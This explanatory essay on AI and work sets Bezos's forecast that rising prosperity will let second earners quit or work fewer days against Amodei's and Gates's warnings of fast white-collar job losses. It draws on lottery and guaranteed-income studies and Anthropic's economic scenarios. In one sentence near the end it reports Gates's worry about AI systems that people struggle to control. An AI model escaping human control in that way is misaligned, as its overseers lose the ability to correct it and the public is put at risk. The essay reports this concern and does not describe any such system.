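
However, AI helps mainly with permits rather than zoning. Zoning rules determine what an owner may build on a lot, and a permit confirms that a particular plan follows those rules. If a lot is zoned for one house, software will cut the wait for a decision on a ten-apartment plan from nine months to ten seconds, but the builder still won't be allowed to build the apartments.

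Faster permits would still save some money. Suppose a developer borrows $1 million at 8% to buy a site for ten apartments, then waits two years for permission. The interest comes to about $166,000, or $16,600 per apartment, which is about 4% of the price of a $400,000 apartment. The cost of permits seems to be higher than that, because the developer also pays consultants and may be refused. Evan Soltas and Jonathan Gruber found that developers in Los Angeles pay about 50% more for land that comes with approved plans.

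Los Angeles is also one of the places trying Bezos's idea. After the fires of January 2025, the city and county turned to software from Archistar that checks plans for new houses against local codes. It shows the applicant what to correct, much as Bezos described, but officials still issue the permit. A house that replaces one on the same lot is the easiest case for such a tool. Larger projects often need public hearings, environmental reviews and the consent of several departments, and checking the drawings faster shortens only one of those steps.

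Much of the delay exists because some people want it. Meyers and colleagues put the homeownership rate at 65%, and for many owners the house is most of their wealth. A fall in prices large enough to help young couples would make these owners poorer, at least on paper, and they vote in local elections. AI can't settle that conflict, though it may make it harder to blame the delay on a shortage of planning staff.

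### Richer families and scarce land

If AI does make families richer, some of the gain will go into land. Suppose 200 families want to live near a good school and there are 100 homes. Prices will rise until only 100 families are willing to pay. If everybody's income doubles, they can all bid more, and the price may roughly double. Still only 100 families get a home, and the gain goes to whoever already owned the homes. Warren and Tyagi's account of a bidding war suggests that couples who keep both jobs would have an advantage over those who don't.

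The obvious way to make housing cheaper is to build more of it. If the town allows 100 more homes near the school, the price only has to be low enough for the last of the 200 families. Two studies suggest that this works in practice. Brian Asquith, Evan Mast and Davin Reed found that large new apartment buildings in low-income parts of American cities lowered nearby rents by about 6% compared with what they would otherwise have been. Auckland, in New Zealand, allowed denser housing on most of its residential land in 2016. Ryan Greenaway-McGrevy compared its rents with a weighted average of similar places and estimated that six years later, family-sized homes rented for over 20% less than they would have without the reform.

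An effect of that size would save a renting family more than halving the price of its groceries. Shelter takes 22% of the average household's spending and groceries take 8%. Renters usually spend more than average on shelter, so they might save 5% or 6% of their budget every year. But zoning changes, not AI, produced the effect in Auckland.

More building can't solve the whole cost problem, because only some children can go to the best school in the district, even if a city allows enough construction for everybody to have a bigger home. Parents who want to be ahead of other families will keep bidding for that advantage however rich they get. Improving the other schools would help them more than cheaper construction would.

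### Falling prices and deflation

Bezos told Sorkin in May that he expected "deflation of certain core" things, then broke off and began a sentence with "everything". The difference matters because deflation normally means a fall in the average of all prices, which central banks work hard to prevent. Individual prices often fall even when the average rises, as television prices did during 25 years in which prices overall nearly doubled.

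Deflation makes debts harder to repay. If prices and pay both fall by 20%, a family with a $2,000 mortgage payment still owes $2,000 a month out of a smaller paycheck. People may also put off spending if they expect lower prices next year, which leads to job losses. Deflation caused by rising productivity is less dangerous, since pay needn't fall. American prices fell gradually for much of the late nineteenth century while the economy grew quickly, although farmers with debts suffered.

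The Federal Reserve aims for inflation of 2% a year. If AI pulled inflation below that, the Fed would cut interest rates to encourage spending, and buy bonds if rates were already near zero. If AI made 30% of what people buy 5% cheaper every year, other prices would have to rise by an average of 5% a year to keep overall inflation at 2%. Rent and childcare could therefore go up quickly even if AI made other things cheaper, as Bezos predicts, and pay would have to rise with them for families to come out ahead.

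Consumer prices rose 3.8% between January and October 2026, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' Consumer Price Index went from 325.3 to 337.5. Gasoline accounted for a large part of the increase. It cost 37% more than a year earlier, for reasons that had little to do with AI. Of the few items for which the bureau could publish a twelve-month change, only used cars had become cheaper.

Couples with a mortgage would be better off if the Fed succeeded and the gains came as higher pay. Suppose two people each bring home $4,000 a month and spend all $8,000, including $2,000 on a fixed-rate mortgage. If every other price halves and pay stays the same, their bills fall to $5,000, which is still more than either of them brings home. If prices stay the same and pay doubles, one of them brings home $8,000 and can cover everything.

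## Whether second earners would stop working and employers would run short of staff

A couple who could live on one paycheck may still want two. Bezos is counting on the income effect, which is the tendency of people to work less when they are richer. But a general rise in pay also makes quitting more expensive. If somebody's pay goes from $20 an hour to $30, staying home for an eight-hour day costs the family $240 instead of $160. This is the substitution effect, and it encourages people to work more.

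Which effect is stronger varies from couple to couple. Suppose all pay rises by 50% and prices stay the same. Ann and Beth, whose husbands work full-time, could each earn $20 an hour before the rise and $30 after.

| | Ann | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest hourly pay she would work for, before the rise | $16 | $24 |
| What she does when jobs pay $20 | Works | Stays home |
| Lowest hourly pay she would work for, after the rise | $33 | $28 |
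| What she does when jobs pay $30 | Quits | Takes a job |

Their husbands' raises make both families richer, so both women now want higher pay to work. Ann was working mainly to cover the bills, and once her husband can cover them, she would need $33 an hour to keep working. Beth had always wanted a job that paid enough, and now she can get one.

Falling prices have the same two effects. They make both families richer, which gives Ann a reason to quit. But if prices halve, an hour of work also buys twice as much, which gives Beth a reason to start.

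### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

The British economist John Maynard Keynes made a similar forecast during the Depression. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that living standards in the richer countries would be four to eight times higher within a hundred years. People might then work only fifteen hours a week, mostly because they would be unhappy with nothing to do. Keynes wanted the remaining work shared as widely as possible, while Bezos expects one partner in many couples to do all of the couple's paid work.

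Keynes thought people would stop wanting more once growth met their absolute needs, such as food and warmth, which they feel whatever their neighbors have. He admitted that a second kind of need, for things that make people feel superior to others, may have no limit. A house near the best school is a need of this second kind.

Keynes was right about living standards. American output per person is roughly seven times what it was in 1930, but full-time workers still work about 40 hours a week. *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future* (Boppart and Krusell, 2016) concludes that Keynes was right that hours would fall but greatly overestimated how much. In 25 countries, average hours worked per person fell by a little under 0.5% a year between 1870 and 1998. Across all the paper's data, the decline is between 0.3% and 0.5% a year, a pace at which hours would take around 175 years to halve.

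Timo Boppart and Per Krusell explain this slow decline with an income effect slightly stronger than the substitution effect. In their model, when productivity is multiplied by g, hours worked are multiplied by g^(−ν), where ν is zero if the two effects cancel out and positive if the income effect is stronger. If hours fall 0.4% a year while productivity grows 2% a year, ν is about 0.2. Doubling productivity then reduces hours by 13%, so a couple who work 80 hours a week between them would cut back to about 70. Productivity would have to be 32 times as high for them to cut back to 40 hours, the equivalent of one full-time job.

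Nearly all of the decline came from workers putting in shorter hours, and the share of people with jobs shows no clear long-run trend. Hours per worker also kept falling in the United States after the Second World War, but total hours per person hardly changed because more women took jobs. This history supports Bezos's prediction of a shorter workweek better than his prediction that one partner will quit, though if hours fall by 0.4% a year, the three-day week would take nearly 130 years to arrive.

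### What lottery winners do

Historical trends reflect changes in laws, schooling and social expectations as well as the effect of being richer on how much people work. Lottery winners offer a better test of that effect, because a prize makes them richer without changing what their jobs pay.

In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) studied about 200,000 players in three Swedish lotteries, aged 21 to 64 when they won or took part. People who buy more tickets win more often and may differ from other players in other ways, so the researchers compared only players with the same chance of a given prize. In one lottery, for example, they compared people who had each won a single prize, small or large, in the same monthly draw.

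Winners earned about $1.07 less a year before tax for every $100 they won. A prize of a million kronor, or about $140,000, shortened the average workweek by 1.3 hours and lowered the chance of working at all by about two percentage points. Winners cut back almost at once, and their earnings stayed lower for at least ten years. Lump sums and monthly installments had similar effects.

Among married couples, the lottery winner's annual earnings fell by 98 cents per $100 won and the spouse's by 52 cents. This fits poorly with Bezos's treatment of the couple as one decision-maker with one budget, because it then wouldn't matter which partner had won. The winner consistently cut back more, and the researchers found no clear sign that it mattered whether the winner was the husband or the wife, or the higher or lower earner. One partner's windfall may therefore do less to free the other from work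 than a shared budget would suggest.

American lottery winners cut their earnings far more. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) used the tax records of 90,731 people who won at least $30,000, and compared them with people who won in later years. The study spread each prize over the winner's remaining life to estimate how much it added to the family's yearly income. For each extra dollar a year, the household earned about 50 cents less, paid 10 cents less tax on its earnings and spent 60 cents more.

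About 40% of the fall in household earnings came from people who stopped working altogether. Winning $100,000 per adult reduced the share of adults with jobs by 6.3 percentage points in the poorest quarter of households and by 2 points in the richest quarter. The richest households gave up more earnings per dollar won, but mostly by working less or taking lower-paid work.

This is the strongest evidence for Bezos's claim about second earners. If the couple who earn $80,000 and $40,000 received another $60,000 a year whether or not they worked, and cut their earnings by 50 cents for each extra dollar, they would give up $30,000, or three-quarters of the smaller paycheck. The actual drop would probably be smaller, since winners of bigger prizes cut back less for each dollar they won.

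### A thousand dollars a month

Lottery players may differ from other people, and a randomized trial avoids that problem. OpenResearch, a nonprofit lab, organized a large one in Texas and Illinois. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, founded the lab, according to The 19th (2024). *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) reports the trial's results. For three years, 1,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40 received $1,000 a month, and a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. The larger payment equaled about 40% of the average participant's household income.

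An unconditional 40% increase in income led recipients and their partners to work a combined 2.5 fewer hours a week, a drop of 5% to 6%. The partners cut back about as much as the recipients did. Recipients were also 4.1 percentage points less likely to have a job than the control group.

Recipients didn't cut back on work compared with before the payments. Their household income, excluding the payments, rose from about $30,000 at the start to $45,710 in the third year, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, which uses earlier calculations. The control group's income rose to $50,970.

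Bezos also expects people to drop second jobs, but recipients who cut back mostly left their main job, and few gave up only a second one. Vivalt and colleagues think this is because many low-paid jobs offer little choice of hours. At the start of the trial, 44% of participants with jobs would have preferred more or fewer hours. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure, and the researchers could rule out even a small increase in time spent on childcare.

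A sensible person wouldn't give up a good career for payments that would end after three years. The effect on work grew during the trial but seemed to shrink towards the end, as recipients searched harder for jobs. A permanent gain in income might persuade more people to quit.

| | Extra money | Earnings given up per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish lotteries | Prizes of many sizes | About 8 cents after tax, by the winner alone |
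| American lotteries | Prizes of $30,000 or more | About 50 cents before tax, by the household |
| OpenResearch trial | $1,000 a month for three years | About 28 cents before tax, by the household |

The studies' different measures explain part of the range, but when Golosov and colleagues calculated their response and the Swedish one the same way, theirs was still much larger. In all three studies, people used most of the money to live better and only some of it to work less.

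### Why a raise differs from a windfall

Studies of windfalls such as lottery wins probably overstate how many people would quit if everybody's pay went up. Lottery winners keep the money even if they quit, so these studies measure only the income effect, whereas people benefit from a raise only if they keep working. Lottery winners also get richer while their neighbors don't, but after a general rise in pay the neighbors can bid more for houses too.

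A lottery winner who wants a three-day week has to find an employer who offers one. If millions of people wanted it at once, employers would have more reason to reorganize work around it, which favors Bezos's prediction.

For a wife, her husband's raise is like a windfall, while her own raise is a reason to keep working. Francine Blau and Lawrence Kahn estimated both responses for American wives between 1980 and 2000:

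| | 1980 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in her hours if her own pay rises 10% | About +8% | About +4% |
| Change in her hours if her husband's pay rises 10% | About −3.5% | About −2% |

The figures for 2000 imply that a wife would work about 2% more if her pay and her husband's pay both rose by 10%. That is the opposite of what Bezos predicts. But these estimates come from comparing couples with different wages, and they may be a poor guide to what would happen if pay doubled.

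Both responses roughly halved over twenty years, which suggests that wives were coming to treat their jobs more as husbands do. The Swedish lottery results are consistent with this. Women who won did not cut back on work more than men who won, and the researchers could rule out a response more than 9% larger than men's.

Bezos's prediction is more likely to come true for couples who get richer without both partners' pay going up. If AI makes an engineer's work much more valuable but leaves a teacher's pay where it was, a teacher married to an engineer gets only the income effect. Similarly, wives of highly paid men worked less in the 1990s. Rising share prices also make people who own a lot of stock richer without making their jobs pay more. If the owners of companies keep most of the gains from AI, some well-off couples may quit or retire early, while couples who live on their wages can't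 afford to.

### Who would leave

Many people would like to stay home if they didn't need the money, but most would rather have a job. When Gallup asked Americans in 2019 which they would prefer if they were free to either have a job or take care of the house and family, 56% of women and about three-quarters of men chose a job. Mothers with children under 18 split roughly evenly. When Pew asked mothers in 2012 what would be ideal for them, 47% chose part-time work, 32% full-time work and 20% no paid job. These answers suggest that mothers who could afford to cut back would more often want shorter hours than no job.

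Part-time workers give up the least money by quitting. In Compton, California, an organization paid low-income households about $450 a month for two years. According to *Household Responses to Guaranteed Income*, the payments had no significant effect on how much full-time workers worked, but labor force participation was lower among recipients who had been working under 20 hours a week. If a general rise in living standards led the same kind of workers to quit, many people could leave their jobs while total hours worked fell relatively little.

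Bezos doesn't say which partner will stop working. A couple loses less money if the lower earner quits, and in most American marriages that is the wife. Mothers are still much more likely than fathers to stay home while the other parent works full-time. Even if husbands and wives respond to extra money in the same way, most of those who quit would probably be women.

Anyone who stops working also gives up future pay. Suppose a woman earns $50,000, stops working for five years, and then earns 10% less than she otherwise would have for the next 25. The break costs her $250,000 in pay during those five years and another $125,000 afterwards, plus part of her pension. Even working less may hurt a person's career. *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics* (Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues, 2026) found that, among families in the OpenResearch trial, recipients' partners were less likely to be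 promoted or to move to a better job.

The risk is greater if AI changes jobs quickly, because someone who quits in 2028 may find in 2033 that her old job no longer exists. Since she may not be able to undo the decision, couples have a reason to wait until they are confident the gains will last.

### The second job as insurance

A second income also protects a family against losing the first. If every worker has a one-in-ten chance of being laid off this year, a couple who earn $60,000 each are less likely to lose their whole income than a couple with one earner on $120,000.

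| | Two earners on $60,000 | One earner on $120,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of keeping all earnings | 81% | 90% |
| Chance of losing half | 18% | 0% |
| Chance of losing everything | 1% | 10% |

Both couples lose the same amount on average, but the one-earner couple is ten times as likely to be left with nothing. The table assumes that one partner's layoff doesn't make the other's more likely. Two programmers at the same company have much less protection, since the same software could replace both.

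A one-earner family does have the insurance that Warren and Tyagi described, a partner at home who can look for work. Richard Blundell, Luigi Pistaferri and Itay Saporta-Eksten found that American couples protect their spending this way when one partner's wage falls. But it helps only if the partner can find a job, which would happen quickly in the labor shortage Bezos predicts but could take a long time if unemployment reached the 10% to 20% that Amodei warned of.

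Whether a couple can safely give up a paycheck depends partly on whose forecast is right. If couples fear that Amodei is right, they have a reason to keep both jobs even if they could live on one paycheck, and the labor shortage Bezos predicts becomes less likely.

### Whether employers would run short

The United States has roughly 30 million married couples in which both partners work, and about 160 million workers in all. If one partner quit in a tenth of those couples, employers would lose about 3 million people, or 2% of the workforce. At the recent rate of productivity growth, the remaining workers could make up for the lost output in about a year.

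Suppose AI raises output per hour by 50%, and second earners quitting cuts total working hours by 10%. The remaining workers can produce 35% more than the whole workforce did before (1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35). As in the toy economy, employers run short of staff only if customers want more than that. Families whose second earner quit won't be buying much more, since they took their gains as time at home, so the extra demand has to come from other customers.

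Even if demand is that strong, higher pay should gradually end the shortage. Suppose a hospital has 100 nurses and ten of them quit because their families no longer need the money. The hospital raises pay by 10%, four of the ten come back, and managers find they can run the wards with 94. The hospital now has fewer nurses and higher costs, but no unfilled jobs. A shortage lasts longer where pay is slow to change, as in many public schools, or where new workers need years of training.

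The raise could also lead more nurses to quit, if it lets a few more of their families live on one income. But the lottery studies suggest this effect would be small, and the raise gives every nurse a reason to stay.

Bezos answers that people will never run out of problems to solve. He told Faber that almost everybody has ideas for inventions, but that 99.9% of the time those ideas never leave their heads because they are too hard to carry out. If they were easier, he argued, people would start far more projects. Vik Bajaj, his co-chief executive at Prometheus, said in the same interview that "what really creates jobs is invention". Faber objected that companies are already automating factories. Bajaj agreed, but expected more jobs in engineering and manufacturing as people invent more things.

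New industries replaced the jobs lost to farm machinery, but Bezos's own example shows how much new demand that would take this time. According to CNBC's June transcript, he wants to let a team of a thousand people design a jet engine in as little as one year instead of ten. To keep the same engineers busy, companies would have to design ten times as many engines, or twenty times as many if AI later did half of the remaining work. Airlines may well want better engines more often, but they would have to pay for them, and manufacturers would have to test and build them.

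A more basic objection is that AI could do the new work as well. Prometheus itself is trying to build an artificial engineer. Bezos's forecast requires AI to be good enough to make families much richer while still leaving enough of each new project for people to do. Otherwise the result is what Keynes called "technological unemployment", which happens when people find ways to save labor faster than they find new uses for it. Keynes thought it would be temporary, but he was writing about machines that couldn't do the new work too.

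Endless wants also make couples less likely to give up a paycheck, because a couple who always want a bigger house or a better vacation will keep both jobs to pay for them. Bezos can be right both that wants are endless and that second earners will quit only if the people who want more are mostly not the people who quit. That is possible, since companies and rich investors could provide much of the demand while middle-income parents stop working, but it is a narrower claim than the one he makes.

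Shortages in particular jobs are much more plausible than a shortage everywhere. Women hold about three-quarters of the jobs in American health care and social assistance, where much of the work is physical and AI can't yet do it. If many wives left paid work, hospitals and nursing homes could struggle to hire while software companies were laying people off. Programmers can't quickly retrain as nurses, so the labor shortage Bezos predicts and the unemployment Amodei warns of could happen at the same time.

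### One income by choice or after a layoff

A rise in the number of one-earner families wouldn't by itself show that Bezos was right, because layoffs would produce one too. Consider again the couple who earn $80,000 and $40,000, with prices unchanged:

| | Family income with one earner | Income if both had jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Pay rises 50%, and the second earner quits | $120,000 | $180,000 |
| Pay doesn't rise, and the second earner is laid off | $80,000 | $120,000 |
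| Pay rises 50%, and the second earner is laid off | $120,000 | $180,000 |

Bezos is describing the family in the top row, which chose to give up $60,000 a year to have more time. Many of the 30,000 people whose corporate jobs Amazon cut may have families more like the one in the middle row, at least until they find other work.

The family in the bottom row is the hardest to classify. It has as much money as the family in the top row, enough to manage well, but the second earner wanted to work and has lost a paycheck, a career and the family's insurance. If AI makes most people richer and also takes many of their jobs, a lot of families could end up like this, and they would look successful if judged by average incomes.

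Official statistics can also obscure the difference between people who gave up looking for work and people who chose to stay home. The government counts people as unemployed only if they are available for work and have recently looked for it, or are waiting to be called back from a layoff. Someone who loses a job and eventually stops looking is out of the labor force, and so is a parent who is happy to be at home. The Current Population Survey records whether people outside the labor force want a job, which tests Bezos's claim better than the number of one-earner families does.

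Pay and vacancies are another way to tell whether people are quitting because they can afford to or losing their jobs to AI. If they are quitting, vacancies and pay should both rise as employers compete for the remaining workers. Pay should grow more slowly or fall if employers are cutting jobs because AI does the work, since there are then more applicants for each vacancy.

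## Why Amodei and Gates expect a harder transition

Amodei and Gates agree with Bezos that AI will make the world far richer. They worry about the years before that, because they think AI will replace workers faster than those workers can find something else to do.

### How Amodei's forecast has changed

In May 2025, Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10% to 20%. He had been much less gloomy seven months earlier in *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024), an essay about how well things could turn out. There he argued that as long as AI is better at only 90% of a job, the other 10% will grow until it keeps nearly everybody employed. He expected this to end eventually, once AI could do everything well and cheaply enough.

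Amodei gave his reasons for the darker forecast in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026). According to *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" there and warned of a lasting underclass of people with no job or very low pay. By May he had returned to the argument from 2024 that if AI does 90% of a job, "the 10% kind of expands to be 100% of what people do", and each worker gets about ten times as much done.

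In June, Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026). 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026) reported that he thought large and lasting job losses quite likely even if everyone tried to soften the blow, and suspected that they might be inherent to a technology that copies so much of human thinking. A week later, on 17 June, Gioino wrote in Fortune that Amodei and Sam Altman had walked back their predictions before their companies' stock market listings, which was a fair description of Amodei in May but was already out of date.

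The June essay is more about what governments should do about unemployment than how bad it might get. It is gloomier than the Axios interview about how long unemployment might last, because the interview's figure of 10% to 20% could describe a terrible recession that would eventually end. Anthropic (2026) was more guarded in the policy framework it published that month, writing that some displacement "may be an intrinsic consequence of the technology" but that the company could not say how much, or whether the shock would be temporary.

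Amodei's deadline has also moved. 虎嗅网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代：AI指数级增长中的安全红线与文明契约* (2026) summarizes an interview from around the same time in which he again predicted that AI would replace large numbers of entry-level office workers in the next one to five years. Counted from that interview, the five years end in June 2031 instead of May 2030. On 25 November, Puri's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (2026) still reported a five-year warning. If the five years start again with every interview, nobody can show that he was wrong, so the May 2025 version is the one to hold him to.

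In September Amodei went further and called for AI development to slow down, though *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA* (Puel, 2026) presents this as a response to existential risks, not job losses.

### Why the speed matters

American farming lost most of its jobs over about a century without causing permanent mass unemployment. The damage from losing a given number of jobs depends on how fast they disappear and how long the workers need to find other work.

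Suppose a fifth of America's roughly 100 million white-collar jobs are entry-level, which is a guess, and half of those disappear. Then 10 million jobs would be lost in a workforce of about 160 million. If the losses come at a steady pace, the number of people out of work at any time is the number who lose their jobs each year multiplied by the years they spend looking for another. The table shows how much this would add to the unemployment rate at its peak.

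| Time in which 10 million jobs disappear | Everyone finds new work in six months | Everyone finds new work in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | +0.2 points | +0.6 points |
| 5 years | +0.6 points | +2.5 points |
| 2 years | +1.6 points | +6.3 points |

Unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, so only the worst case in the table would bring it to even the bottom of Amodei's range. If people never found new work, unemployment would rise by 6.3 points no matter how slowly the jobs disappeared. His forecasts of job losses and unemployment are therefore consistent only if the losses happen very fast or last very long. For unemployment to reach 20%, AI would also have to eliminate many experienced workers' jobs, because permanently losing all 20 million entry-level jobs would raise it to only about 17%.

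Amodei thinks job losses will be fast because AI is improving so quickly. In the June essay he points out that four years earlier AI could barely write a coherent line of code, and that it now does most of the programming at the leading AI companies. He thinks another year or two at this pace would probably produce what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", while Congress can take several years to pass a law. He also said in the June interview that AI was already making research and development 20% to 30% more productive, and that this figure was growing exponentially.

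Amodei expects people to have trouble finding new work because AI can do so many kinds of mental work at once. Power looms replaced weavers but couldn't do other jobs, such as bookkeeping. A junior lawyer who loses a job today might try consulting or finance, but AI is becoming able to do the junior work there too.

In the January essay, Amodei adds that AI tends to progress from the easier work in a field to the harder work. Retraining helps much less if AI already outperforms most beginners in every office job. He also doesn't expect new tasks to keep displaced workers employed for long. When people find something AI does badly, developers train the next model to do it better, so workers who switch to that task may soon have to switch again.

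His best evidence comes from programming, which is unusually well suited to AI. A computer can run a program and check whether it works, so developers can train AI on millions of attempts that are clearly right or wrong. Nobody can check so quickly whether a manager handled a dispute well or a salesperson kept a customer's trust. AI has also improved at many other kinds of work, but office jobs may not all change as fast as programming has.

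### Anthropic's three scenarios

In September 2026 the Anthropic Institute published the modest, substantial and extreme scenarios whose productivity figures appeared earlier. In the model behind them, Korinek and colleagues divide workers into two groups. Knowledge workers, in management, professional, sales and office jobs, make up 62% of the workforce. The rest, such as electricians and construction workers, do work that AI doesn't affect directly. As AI takes over knowledge work, some knowledge workers have to look for jobs in the other group.

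The scenarios differ in how much work AI affects and how disruptive those effects are. Changes in pay are relative to the same economy without AI.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of all tasks that AI has reached | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of AI's work that it does without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 that AI automates | 50 | 25 | 0 |
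| **Results in 2030** | | | |
| Pay of knowledge workers | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay of other workers | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Knowledge jobs, change since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among knowledge workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labor share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Korinek and colleagues also assume that displaced workers find it harder to change occupations in the more disruptive scenarios. They have some evidence for this. Among unemployed sales and office workers who find a job, 28% find it outside knowledge work, compared with 10% of managers and professionals. If many workers were searching at once, before other employers had created new jobs, switching would presumably be even harder.

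Some economists at Amodei's own company reach the unemployment he has warned of only in their extreme scenario, and even then only near the bottom of his range. One of them, Peter McCrory, who heads economics at Anthropic, wrote in July that he didn't expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year. That is consistent with the extreme scenario, because the three scenarios hardly diverge before the end of 2027. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that the next year or two could show which scenario the economy is following.

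In the extreme scenario, Bezos could be right about some families and Amodei about others. Suppose an electrician earns $80,000 and is married to a receptionist who earns $30,000. If pay would have grown 2% a year without AI, the electrician would make about $114,000 by 2030, after inflation. That is more than the $110,000 the couple used to earn together, so the receptionist could quit. A couple with two office jobs that pay $60,000 each would make about $114,000 by then if both partners kept their jobs, which is $6,000 less than before. If layoffs hit people independently, about a third of such couples would have at least one partner out of work.

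The unemployment rate may not be the best measure of the damage. Korinek and colleagues assume that employers are somewhat slow to cut pay. If pay instead adjusts at once in their extreme scenario, unemployment among knowledge workers is only 2.6%, but their pay ends up 42% lower than it would have been without AI. If pay adjusts very slowly, it stays close to normal and unemployment among knowledge workers reaches 24%. Amodei could therefore be wrong about unemployment simply because workers accepted large pay cuts.

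The results also depend on how easily companies can add data centers and other equipment. Under the standard assumption about investment, the average wage in the extreme scenario is 9.7% higher than without AI. If investment responds only a third as strongly, the average wage is 9.2% lower than without AI, because workers have less equipment to work with and the owners of scarce equipment collect more of the gain. Even under the standard assumption, total pay in the extreme scenario is almost the same as without AI, while income from capital is 81% higher.

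The model leaves out several things that could make the transition harder. It doesn't include the further job losses that can follow when people who lose their jobs spend less. In the model, displaced workers who change occupations immediately earn the full wage of their new group, although in the past those who found new work typically took a pay cut of 10% to 20%. The model also has no advanced robots, so it doesn't cover what would happen if AI learned to do the electrician's job.

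The split into two groups is also very rough. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a version for general readers, suggests that coders might become electricians or nurses, but the technical paper counts nurses as knowledge workers. Anthropic lists other criticisms from economists who read a draft. Some doubted that the jobs most exposed to AI will shrink at all, and some thought the extreme scenario was better as a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario already understated what the data show.

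The public expects something in the middle. In August, Anthropic surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do and how much people will use it, then ran their answers through the model. The typical answers gave results close to the substantial scenario, and about one person in ten gave answers in line with the extreme one.

### Gates's change of mind

Gates was much calmer about AI and jobs in 2025. Coacci (2025) quotes him saying that higher productivity can free people up for smaller school classes or longer vacations, "so it's not a bad thing". In his January 2026 annual letter, Gates (2026) still called himself an optimist, mainly because of what AI could do for innovation, though he found it harder than usual to see the world improving. Fortune (2026) reports that he expected the effects on jobs to grow over the next five years and suggested that people could work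 shorter hours instead of losing their jobs.

Then Gates looked closely at Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that technology had stunned him only three times: when he first saw a graphical interface in 1980, when OpenAI showed him what became ChatGPT in 2022, and again in 2026. Programming is the subject he knows best, and he now considers AI better at it than he is "in a meaningful sense".

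Gates said that earlier inventions created more jobs than they destroyed, but that he can't believe people in the industry expect AI to do the same. He called the AI era "utterly, absolutely, completely, totally different", but acknowledged that few people in technology agree with him. In his August essay, *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (Gates, 2026), he expects many jobs to disappear forever.

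Gates is more pessimistic than Anthropic's economists about blue-collar work, which he expects AI and robots to disrupt too. In the extreme scenario, construction workers and electricians get large raises because robots can't replace them. If Gates is right and robots arrive soon enough, those raises may never come, and displaced office workers will have fewer jobs to move into.

Besides job losses, he worries about dangers that could arise even without mass unemployment. GeekWire lists those in the essay: fraud and deepfakes, cyberattacks on power grids and other vital systems, engineered diseases, weapons that kill without a human decision, and the effect of AI on how children grow up. Axios reported that he also worries about AI systems that people struggle to control.

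He thinks governments lack a plan and the institutions to carry it out. He wants them to build those institutions "before unemployment rises sharply", according to Fortune (2026). He also thinks AI could make governments better at this work by getting help to people faster. That would matter a great deal to somebody waiting months for unemployment benefits, but governments would still have to decide whom to help and how to pay for it.

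### The two-day workweek

Gates first raised the idea of a two-day workweek before the essay. On television in February 2025, he asked what jobs would be like once AI could do most things and whether people should work only two or three days a week. Gates is suggesting a way to share out the remaining work, whereas Bezos expects people to choose a three-day week because they can afford to work less.

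If an office of five people has only enough work for four, the employer can lay one person off or put everyone on a four-day week. The total hours are the same, but with the shorter week nobody loses a job. Employers often prefer the layoff because they pay for health insurance and training per person, and four people are simpler to manage than five. Without a law or subsidy that changes this, shorter weeks probably won't spread fast enough to prevent many layoffs.

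Someone who goes from working five days a week to two also has to earn two and a half times as much per hour to take home the same amount. Hourly pay would take 44 years to rise that much at 2.1% a year. At the 10% a year that Amodei has talked about, it would take under ten years, but growth that fast would probably bring the upheaval Gates worries about.

His other idea is to keep some work for people even when machines could do it. The National (2026) quotes his prediction that "we'll set aside certain things for only people to do", a category he calls Human Reserved. This would protect jobs but keep those services expensive. If a country reserved childcare for people, day care would keep getting more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Many parents would happily pay for human care, but its rising price would work against Bezos's hope that falling prices will let families live on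 less.

### Companies may adopt AI slowly

The best reason to expect a gentler transition is that companies usually take a long time to adopt new technology. Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace*, reports that people use AI for only a fraction of the work it could already do. Korinek and colleagues estimate that by mid-2026 AI could significantly affect tasks worth 14% of the economy, and that people used it about 10% of the time on those tasks, so AI had reached roughly 1.4% of all work. That share would have to be more than 20 times as large by 2030 to match the extreme scenario.

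People usually compare AI's adoption to that of electric motors. The economic historian Paul David found that motors supplied less than 5% of the power in American factories in 1899, almost two decades after the first power stations opened, and took about another 20 years to reach half. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings before motors saved them much money. Similarly, many companies now have to reorganize their work before AI helps them.

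Amodei replies that his five-year forecast already allows for slow adoption. He expects AI to be capable of doing the work well before the five years are up, which leaves the remaining time for companies to adopt it. He also thinks AI will spread faster than electricity did, because it runs on computers that offices already have and new companies built around AI can take customers from slower ones. In any case, slow adoption only delays the job losses.

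But slow adoption would make the transition much easier. If AI became as capable as in the extreme scenario but companies adopted it only as widely as in the modest one, it would reach 10% of all tasks by 2030, slightly less than in the substantial scenario. Over a longer period, more people could retire before losing their jobs, and students could choose different careers. The same delay would hold back the productivity growth that Bezos is counting on, so it would weaken his forecast as much as Amodei's.

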